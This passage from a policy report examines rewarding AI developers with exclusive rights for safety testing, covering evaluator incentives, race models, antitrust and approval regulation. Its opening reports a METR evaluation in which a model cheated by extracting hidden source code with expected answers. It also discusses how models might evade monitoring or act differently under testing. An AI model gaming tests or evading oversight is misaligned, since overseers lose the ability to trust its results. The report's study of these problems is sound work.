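The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

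| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If a law had denied the reward to models with a horizon above 50 hours, the model would have passed or failed depending on the scoring rule used. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two honest evaluators could get different results.

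METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company that would have received the reward. The conclusion may well be right, but it came from expert judgement rather than from the test.

A clean result can be ambiguous too. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents of misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. METR says that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers don't get in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

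Some results are more reliable. If a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, anyone with access to the same version can try it again. But to pass, a developer would need red-teamers to find no jailbreak, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

These problems matter much less if the government rewards the testing rather than a particular result. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer could have earned the right whichever figure in the table was correct, as long as the evaluators had done the agreed tests and reported all three estimates. Someone would still have to check that the evaluators had tried hard.

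### Paying evaluators to look hard

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a market in which AI companies must use private evaluators licensed by the government. Each evaluator first decides whether to spend 1 extra unit on good detection methods. An evaluator that does so catches an unsafe company with probability p, while one that doesn't catches none.

The companies compete in pairs to develop a valuable AI system, and they see which kind of evaluator they face before deciding how to behave. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. An evaluator that catches an unsafe company forces it to slow down. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when they face a thorough evaluator.

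The government can pay the evaluators in two ways. Under a bounty, an evaluator receives a payment g only when it catches an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it always receives g but has to give it back if it misses a breach it should have caught.

The table gives the evaluator's net payoff for g = 1.2 and p = 0.6, values that Bova and colleagues use in their main simulations.

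| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: cheap | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When every company is unsafe, a thorough evaluator's expected payoff is −1 + pg under a bounty and −1 + p²g under vigilant pay. The p is squared because an evaluator on vigilant pay keeps its money only if it catches both competing companies.

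The bottom row explains the main result. When companies watch their evaluator, they behave well as soon as it becomes thorough, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is. Vigilant pay rewards the evaluator for keeping companies safe, so thorough work is profitable as long as g exceeds its extra cost.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 evaluators and 50 companies that tend to copy more successful peers. They focused mainly on cases where society would want companies to be safe but competition would lead them to cut corners. With bounties, evaluators abandoned good methods and companies stayed unsafe. With vigilant pay, many but not all evaluators became thorough. Once companies are consistently safe, a less thorough evaluator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2, so evaluators can become less thorough and unsafe companies can return.

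The remedy assumes, optimistically, that the government finds out whenever an evaluator misses a breach. If it found out only a quarter of the time, an evaluator that skimped on testing would keep its money in three cases out of four, and g would have to be more than four times the extra cost of thorough work. The government could improve its odds of catching such an evaluator by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many the evaluator finds.

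The model also fits frontier AI imperfectly. There are only a few frontier developers, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead rather than learn by imitation. Evaluators might also refuse to join a market where one miss could ruin them. But the argument against relying on bounties holds as long as a developer can tell how closely its evaluator is looking, even if there aren't 50 companies. That seems realistic when the two work in the same building.

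Even without a bounty, an exclusive right would lead some rivals to look for breaches by its holder, because they gain when the holder loses it. Their tips could be useful, but Bova and colleagues warn that people who earn money by catching breaches may invent or exaggerate them.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and both choose their own evaluators. Six employees of the evaluator METR now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

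In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

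The right to publish matters as much as access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to those in public. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with a lower tier of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has agreed to let its evaluator publicly explain the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

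The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation came before these agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Money can compromise an evaluator even when the evaluator's contract protects it. Anthropic wants evaluators that own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should be more able to risk offending a developer than if it relied on each new contract for income.

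Most legislative proposals would have developers hire their own evaluators. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic's later draft bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registration could keep out incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one on the register. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more for evaluators they think will be favourable.

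Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, addresses this problem most directly. Under its August 2026 blueprint, government examiners do all the work at first, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists. Later, the government and a private verifier chosen by the developer each examine the developer in every area of risk. In the final phase, the developer chooses one private verifier and the government assigns another. Developers pay the fees into a fund run by the regulator, which passes the money on. The blueprint also caps the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer.

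The power to dismiss an evaluator follows much the same pattern. A developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can presumably decline to invite them back, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts only four months. Under a law that simply required developers to hire an evaluator, a strict one could lose the next contract. In ARI's scheme, only the government can withdraw a verifier's accreditation, and verifiers must rotate periodically anyway.

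ARI's pairing also helps the government notice poor work. A marked difference between the two verifiers' assessments prompts a review, and a verifier that acted in bad faith can lose its accreditation. This is close to vigilant pay, but a verifier that was merely lazy would apparently keep its fee. Two lazy verifiers might also agree, which is one reason to keep ARI's rule that the government always does some examinations itself.

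The evaluator assigned by the government should decide whether a developer has done the work required for an exclusive right. An evaluator chosen by the developer shouldn't be able to award its own client a right worth more than a billion dollars, but it can still be very useful for finding problems, especially if the developer's staff trust it enough to talk openly.

### Retesting after updates

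Developers keep changing their models after release. They may train a model further, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards. A law therefore has to settle which changes require new tests and what happens to the exclusive right until those tests are done.

A fixed timetable is the simplest rule. A Massachusetts proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it. Under a fixed timetable, however, a developer could make a large change the day after an assessment and sell the new version for almost four months before the next one.

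The timetable would also work poorly for a short right. If the right lasted five months, the only retest would come one month before it expired, when forfeiture would be only a weak threat.

The alternative is to tie new tests to the size of the change. Anthropic claimed that its 2025 report to METR covered future models within a specified scope. A safety case for an exclusive right could likewise list the changes it covers, and any other change would need new tests. The developer would want a broad list, so the regulator should have final approval. Cheap automated tests on every version could catch changes that turned out larger than expected. Incidents should also prompt new tests. ARI would let incident reports and whistleblowers trigger an examination at any time.

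Urgent safety fixes need an exception. A developer that discovers a jailbreak should be able to block it the same day and test the new version afterwards.

The exclusive right should survive an update but keep its original expiry date. Developers would avoid making improvements, including safety improvements, if every update ended the right, and would release trivial changes to keep rivals out if every update started a new term. A developer that misses a required retest should forfeit the right. A new term would require a new model and a full new round of tests.

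If a retest finds a danger in the update, the developer can return to the previous version and keep its right. If the previous version is dangerous too, the developer may have to withdraw the model. Pausing the term of the right during repairs would give the developer less reason to hide the result.

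## Effects on the race and on competition

If only the first developer to pass the tests earns an exclusive right, a developer can lose more by finishing second than by testing badly. A scheme meant to give developers time for testing could therefore make them hurry. Several economic models help show when this would happen, though none includes a right earned by testing.

### A race between two developers

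*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two identical firms that each decide when to release an AI system. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first firm to release gets a market share α, which is more than half, and the second gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market equally. Waiting improves the product but delays profit and risks losing the larger share.

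In Qi's worked example, quality after t units of time is

q(t) = 1 − e^(−t)

and profit is quality at release times market share, discounted at a rate of 0.1. A firm with no rival waits until t = 2.40. With a rival, waiting that long is risky, because the rival can release slightly earlier and take the larger share. The first release therefore moves forward until leading pays no more than following, at the time t* that solves

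α × e^(−0.1t*) × (1 − e^(−t*)) = (1 − α) × 0.715

The left side is the leader's profit. The follower has already lost the race, so it waits until 2.40 to release, and the discounted quality of its release is 0.715. Qi measures the harm to society as (1 − q)². The table applies these formulas to different market shares.

| First mover's share | Time of first release | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
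| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

An exclusive right for whoever released first, with no testing condition, would be close to the bottom row.

Qi concludes that both firms release at t*, but the payoffs in the example contradict this. With a first mover's share of 0.6, each firm earns 0.24 if they release together, but the second firm earns 0.29 if it waits until time 2.40. The equations therefore predict one rushed release, followed much later by a better one.

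### Adding a test

Suppose a testing condition prevents either firm from releasing until quality reaches 0.7, which takes until t = 1.20. Raising the first mover's share from 0.6 to 0.8 then has no effect on the release date, because neither firm can qualify sooner. The two firms still compete to meet the condition, and both release at 1.20. The condition delays the first release and brings the second forward, but total harm from the two releases falls from 0.25 to 0.18 when the first mover's share is 0.6.

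A large reward is much less dangerous if developers must pass safety tests to get it, provided the tests are hard to fool. If they are easy to fool, the reward gives developers a reason to submit an unfinished model in the hope that it passes.

Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse, because developers have to freeze a model when they submit it for review and would submit earlier to keep their place in the race. This would be a serious objection to most testing schemes, but it doesn't follow from the equations. A fixed delay reduces the leader's and the follower's profits by the same proportion, so both firms submit when they would otherwise have released, and models of the same quality reach the market later.

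A queue of uncertain length would be a bigger problem, since a developer might join early to hold a place. The government could discourage this by awarding the right based on when a developer completes the tests rather than when it applies, and by making failed applicants wait before trying again.

### When money buys speed

Qi assumes that better AI systems do less harm and that a perfect one does none. That is reasonable when the harm comes from a chatbot's mistakes, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon may become more dangerous as it improves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume nearly the opposite. In their model, the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as the leader's capability moves further ahead of safety. The firms race when the risk is low and can restrain themselves without government help when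 it is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Under these assumptions, a gate based on general quality would do little good, so the right would have to depend specifically on safety testing.

Firms in Qi's model also can't go faster by spending more. Real developers can, by buying chips and hiring researchers, and an exclusive right would give them a reason to. If three equally placed developers compete for a right worth $1.25 billion, each developer's one-in-three chance is worth about $417 million. That is more than eight times the $50 million cost of testing in the earlier example, and each developer could spend much of that amount on faster training.

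*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) models three developers who can move faster by using more of their computing power for capability research. Each chooses how much to use during a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share. (Li Gan is not the Gan who studied Texas thrifts.)

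A developer accepts another month's delay only if it would cut the industry's cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's baseline figures this comes to 8.3%. Developers bound by a common rule would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25%, because nobody gains on anybody else.

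An exclusive right for the first to arrive would raise both κ and π. Gan's results for κ show how strongly developers might respond.

| Effect of a head start | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from someone else's scenario and chose κ so that developers would spend half their computing power on research, so these results aren't forecasts. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

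Gan also finds that developers partly cancel out extra safety work by racing harder. When every developer has to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the share spent on research rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. This probably exaggerates the problem, since it leaves no computing for customers, and developers accept that only because Gan's payoffs ignore what customers pay during the takeoff.

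### The number of rivals and what they know

In both Qi's and Gan's models, adding competitors generally speeds up the race. Adding a third firm to Qi's example moves the first release from 0.72 to 0.28 if the leader keeps 60% of the market and the other two share the rest. But if the third firm also took customers from the leader, leaving the leader with 40% and each follower with 30%, the first release would come at 0.88, later than with two firms. The rush depends on how much more the leader gets than each follower, and an exclusive right increases that difference.

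*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it can also stand for how much a company loses by coming second.

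If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. A team's own shortcuts can cause a disaster only if it wins, which is less likely in a larger field, so it takes more risks. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

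| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Reducing the harm a team suffers from losing the race can lower the risk of disaster as much as reducing the number of teams. In a model with five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, halving this harm (e) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

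Extra teams can also make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that a race can become more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are. This is awkward for a testing scheme, because developers could learn that from published test results. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. Their model looks closer to the real industry, because frontier developers watch each other and adjust, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react.

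Developers who know they are losing a race may become less careful about safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player experiment in which people who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about large companies, but a single exclusive right would put the second-place developer under this kind of pressure.

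### One winner, several licences or separate extensions

Developers have the strongest incentive to race when only one can win the right. In the example of developers A and B, B loses its market for a year because it is a month later than A, so both would rush in the months before the right is awarded.

If the government issues several licences, developers will race for the last one. With three licences and four capable developers, a developer that was sure of a licence could take its time, but those competing for the third would hurry as much as they would if there were only one. The government could avoid this by awarding all the licences on a fixed date to the developers that had tested most thoroughly. Finishing early would then bring no advantage, but the evaluators would have to rank the developers' work, and the developer left without a licence would probably sue.

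Alternatively, every developer that completed the tests within, say, three months of the first could share the right. B could then spend an extra month on testing without losing its market, but the right would be worth less to A because A would have to compete with B.

Paediatric exclusivity avoids a race because each company gets six more months of exclusivity on its own drug, whatever its competitors do. Finding something to extend is harder for AI. One candidate, from Avin's blueprint, is the date on which a developer's exclusive control of its model ends. Postponing that date as a reward for good testing wouldn't keep B out, so A would have no reason to try to get the extension before B. But the extension would have value only if the government had first imposed an end date and customers still wanted the model by then.

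The designs that speed up the race least therefore also tend to pay developers the least. A shared right looks like the best compromise when developers are a few months apart, though it would have to last longer to cover the same testing costs.

### Prices, entry and lobbying

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) illustrates what customers could lose if cheaper substitutes disappeared. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 costs $1.40 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $4.40 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $10 and $50. A company that sends 10 million tokens and receives 2 million would pay about $23 for GLM 5.2 and $200 for Fable 5.

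Some of that gap presumably reflects quality. Open-weight models are hard to keep out of the market, so they would limit how far the holder of an exclusive right could raise prices. The customers most exposed to price increases would be those that need a closed model from a large company and would otherwise have used competing suppliers' offers to bargain.

Exclusivity might also slow later research, although there is little direct evidence of this in frontier AI. If B can't release its model for a year, outside researchers can't study it and B has less revenue to pay for the next one. B may also decide not to train an expensive model that it might be unable to sell.

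Critics already make similar complaints about ordinary licensing. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Lyons (2026) argues that established companies can absorb the cost of approval more easily than start-ups. He adds that developers would make their products more alike to meet the requirements, leaving fewer ways to compete. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's joke that utilities have often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition", and notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023.

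Provos argues against Anthropic's proposed rules, which would apply to developers that train models above a certain size, if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. He objects that these thresholds exempt small companies until they become a serious threat, and can cover a well-funded challenger before it has any revenue. Anthropic already pays for the safety teams, lawyers and evaluators that its rivals would need under the rules.

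The argument is weaker for testing costs than for delay. A $50 million test bill is unlikely to keep out a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, since it would equal 5% of that budget. But both critics object to rules that let any qualified developer release its model. An exclusive right would block even developers that had qualified, so their objection applies to it much more strongly.

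The holder would also have a strong reason to lobby, because an extra month of exclusivity is worth $250 million in the earlier example, more than almost any plausible lobbying budget. It could ask for a longer term, a broader definition of a similar model or harder tests for newcomers. Competition doesn't end lobbying either. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thinks the race itself leads developers to lobby for deregulation. Congress could at least make it pointless to lobby the regulator for a longer term by fixing the term in the statute and giving the regulator no power to extend it.

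### Supervising fewer developers

Concentration has some advantages for safety. Qi concludes that fewer competitors mean later and better releases, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and a regulator with 60 examiners could assign 20 to each of three developers but only five to each of twelve. If fewer companies hold frontier models, there are also fewer sets of parameters to steal.

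Rival developers also check each other's work. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing can avoid blind spots specific to one developer. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. An exclusive right would make this harder, because each developer would gain if the rival it was testing failed.

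With only one developer at the frontier, a regulator couldn't compare that developer's testing with anyone else's, and might hesitate to suspend a model that many customers couldn't replace. Depending on few suppliers can also hurt security. Provos recounts that after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial frontier models blocked the company's attempts to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face finished the analysis within hours by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

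Supervising three or four developers looks much safer than relying on one. A government that wants only a few developers doesn't have to exclude anyone, since the cost of training frontier models already keeps most companies out.

### Antitrust law

American developers couldn't create an exclusivity scheme by themselves without risking antitrust liability. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn it without weighing its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which compares the good and bad effects on competition. If two developers agreed that whichever finished testing first would have the market to itself for six months, they would be limiting output, and a safety motive might not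 make the agreement legal.

Felstead analyzes a similar problem for coordinated pausing, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that all developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that pauses on its own should be safe under antitrust law, because it has made no agreement with its competitors. If developers sign a contract with each other to pause, there is a considerable risk that courts will find it illegal *per se*. If each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, courts may still see a joint limit on output, though the auditor's independence would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. Developers that pause because the law requires it don't violate antitrust law.

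Felstead doesn't discuss exclusive rights, but a right created by statute should be in the same position as a compulsory pause. B would stay off the market because Congress had forbidden it to sell, not because it had made a deal with A.

The statute wouldn't protect everything the companies did related to the right. A would take a serious legal risk by paying B to withdraw an application, as would licence holders that agreed on prices. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits companies from creating or maintaining a monopoly by improper means, could also apply if A used its temporary right to keep rivals out after the right expired.

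Developers would still need to work together on test methods, which carries less antitrust risk. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) expects that courts would uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports, but thinks legal uncertainty discourages companies from doing either. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead suggests reviving them with explicit protection for safety research. Congress could also amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already applies the rule of reason to joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output.

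The question has become more pressing since September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns.

A law on exclusivity could list what developers may share, such as test methods, successful attacks and incident reports, and exclude prices and release dates. Release dates would be especially sensitive if exclusivity went to the first developer to qualify, because a developer that knew its rival was only a week behind would be tempted to stop testing early, while one with a three-month lead could take longer.

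## Compared with direct regulation

The obvious alternative to rewarding developers for safety testing is to require it. A requirement covers developers that would turn down a reward. It also puts each developer at less of a disadvantage when it delays a release for testing, because its rivals have to delay theirs too.

### A duty and a reward

| | Duty to test | Exclusive right for testing |
|---|---|---|
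| Who falls under it | Every developer above a legal threshold | Developers that choose to apply |
| Who pays | Developers, and their customers through higher prices | Customers, and the rivals that the right keeps out |
| What the regulator must know | Who is building covered models, what testing is enough and whether they did it | What testing is enough, whether the holder did it, how long the right should last and which rival models it excludes |
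| What happens to a developer that declines | It faces a fine or an order to keep its model off the market | It releases its model without the extra tests, unless a rival's right keeps it out |

The most important difference for safety is which developers each approach covers. A developer that would test carefully anyway has good reason to apply for a reward, but one that cares little about testing can ignore it. In the hypothetical example, a 1.25-month right wouldn't attract a developer whose delay cost twice as much, but a duty to test would still apply to it.

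A duty to test also lowers the cost of delay, because rivals have to wait too. In the example, a developer that waits a month alone loses $200 million. Suppose $150 million of that is business lost to rivals already selling their new models, and the other $50 million is the cost of making its own sales a month later. If every rival has to wait as well, each developer loses only the $50 million. With the $50 million test bill, testing then costs each developer $100 million instead of $250 million. An exclusive right has to cover the full $250 million because rivals outside the scheme keep selling.

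The split is invented, but the conclusion is consistent with Li Gan's model of the race, in which developers accept a delay much more readily under a common rule. The saving shrinks if some competitors escape the rule. If foreign and open-weight developers would take a third of the $150 million, the cost of testing rises by $50 million, from $100 million to $150 million.

A common rule doesn't make cheating less tempting, though. A developer that fakes its tests while its rivals comply avoids the test bill and releases its model a month before they do, which could again be worth about $250 million. If the regulator catches cheats 40% of the time, deterring them takes a fine of $625 million.

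The regulator has to judge the quality of testing under either scheme. If it offers a reward, it doesn't have to find and pursue developers that don't comply, but it does have to decide which rivals to exclude, which is probably harder.

### Approval before release

The strictest form of direct regulation is approval regulation, which gives the regulator a veto over release. Carpenter (2024), in the early draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three parts of Anderljung and colleagues' proposal. These are ways to set and update safety standards, to let regulators see what developers are doing, and to enforce the standards. The licences they suggest are part of enforcement. A regulator that can refuse a licence doesn't have to wait for a developer to break a rule and then take the developer to court.

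*Certified Safe* sets out a detailed procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer that plans to use more than some large amount of computing power needs authorisation before it starts training. It must describe the model, provide a timetable and estimate how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator verifies that the developer has put agreed safety and security measures in place.

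During training, the regulator draws up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card setting out how the developer may deploy it and which precautions the developer must continue. Because the two sides agree on the experiments before seeing the final results, the developer can't drop a test that goes badly without the regulator noticing.

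*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record. By 2024, American commercial aviation had recorded only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes crashes abroad, including two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane and delegated much of the checking to Boeing.

Carpenter and Ezell explain why companies test more when a regulator can refuse approval. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need to convince itself. Even a profitable company also needs approval for its next drug, because new drugs earn more than old ones, and a good reputation with the regulator can make that approval quicker.

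This should work well for frontier AI, where developers release new models every few months and newer models bring in much of the revenue. It resembles the threat of forfeiture but doesn't require keeping rivals out. In the example, if the regulator had a 40% chance of catching a developer that cheated, the threat of adding a little over three months to the review of its next model would be enough to deter it.

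### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for medicines because officials can identify the product and the companies, the tests measure known risks, and companies can't easily hide what they are developing or testing. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and data centre owners may be able to detect the largest training runs.

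The product is harder to define because customers can modify an approved model in ways that make it more dangerous. The regulator then has to decide whether the modified model is still the one it approved. Customers may also know too little about the original model to test the new version properly.

Refusing to approve a model also gives less protection than refusing to approve a drug. A drug that fails its trials does little harm, but thieves can steal an unreleased model, and its developer can keep using it internally, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main ways to evade the rules. This is a good argument for controlling training as well as release.

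The biggest difference between drugs and AI is in the tests. Drug regulators know to look for harms such as liver damage, and trials have enough patients to show how often they happen. Nobody has a comparable list of catastrophic AI risks, let alone their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to financial stress tests, which examine how an institution would cope with a crisis. Stress tests before 2008 didn't consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

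Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but they don't rule it out. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove products already on sale. Congress didn't require evidence of safety before sale until 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. The manufacturer had checked its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. In 1962, Congress also required proof that a drug worked.

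AI regulators could also start with lighter rules, such as incident reporting, and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks could cause damage that is hard to undo.

Most of these problems would affect an exclusive right too. A regulator that can't tell whether testing is good enough for approval also can't tell whether it deserves a reward. Wrongly refusing a reward does less damage than wrongly refusing approval, because the model stays on sale. But a bar on similar models needs an approval requirement, so it would bring all the difficulties of approval as well as its own.

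### The cost of waiting

The main argument against prior approval is that people lose the benefits of a model while they wait for it. The extra round of testing in the report's first example brought society a net gain of $80 million. If the new model would bring its users $500 million a month in benefits that older models don't provide, a five-day delay would cancel that gain. To justify a full month's delay, the testing would have to cut the chance of the $100 billion accident by about five in a thousand, rather than one in a thousand.

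If the accident could do $10 trillion of damage, a month's delay would need to reduce its probability by only about one in 20,000 to be worthwhile. Much of the disagreement about prior approval is about how likely such disasters are, which current tests can't measure well.

Officials may also be too cautious. Critics of drug regulation have long argued that officials are blamed for approving harmful products but rarely for delaying useful ones, because the patients who would have benefited seldom find out. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, particularly after an accident.

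An exclusive right also delays releases, since it works by keeping rival models off the market. In the example of developers A and B, a one-month review would move B's release from April to May. If A's exclusive right barred similar models for a year, B would have to wait until the following March.

### The law in December 2026

The EU requires testing but not prior approval. American states mostly rely on disclosure, while the federal government has held models back without any law specifying which tests they must pass.

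| Rule | Testing | Disclosure | Power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compulsory for the riskiest general-purpose models | Documentation and serious incidents, mainly to regulators | No prior approval, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Public framework, reports on new models, incident reports | None |
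| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Public framework and incident reports | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary, to the government | None |
| September 2026 White House accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

The EU's penalties could be large enough to make providers comply with the duty it imposes. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by October 2026. For a company with annual sales of that size, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, almost four times the fine that would deter cheating in the example. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

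Illinois has also enacted AI safeguards. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, most Democrats in Congress don't want a federal law to weaken the protections in Illinois, California and New York.

The White House accord is less demanding of developers than any of these laws. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits.

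The June executive order is more complicated because the export controls on Anthropic's models followed only ten days later. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that a request isn't really voluntary once the government has shown what can happen to a company that doesn't cooperate. It also worries that, under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

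The argument about power is persuasive. Without a published list of tests, developers also can't be confident that more testing will get a model released sooner. Exclusivity would make favouritism more profitable, because officials could also decide which companies faced competition.

### The bills in Congress

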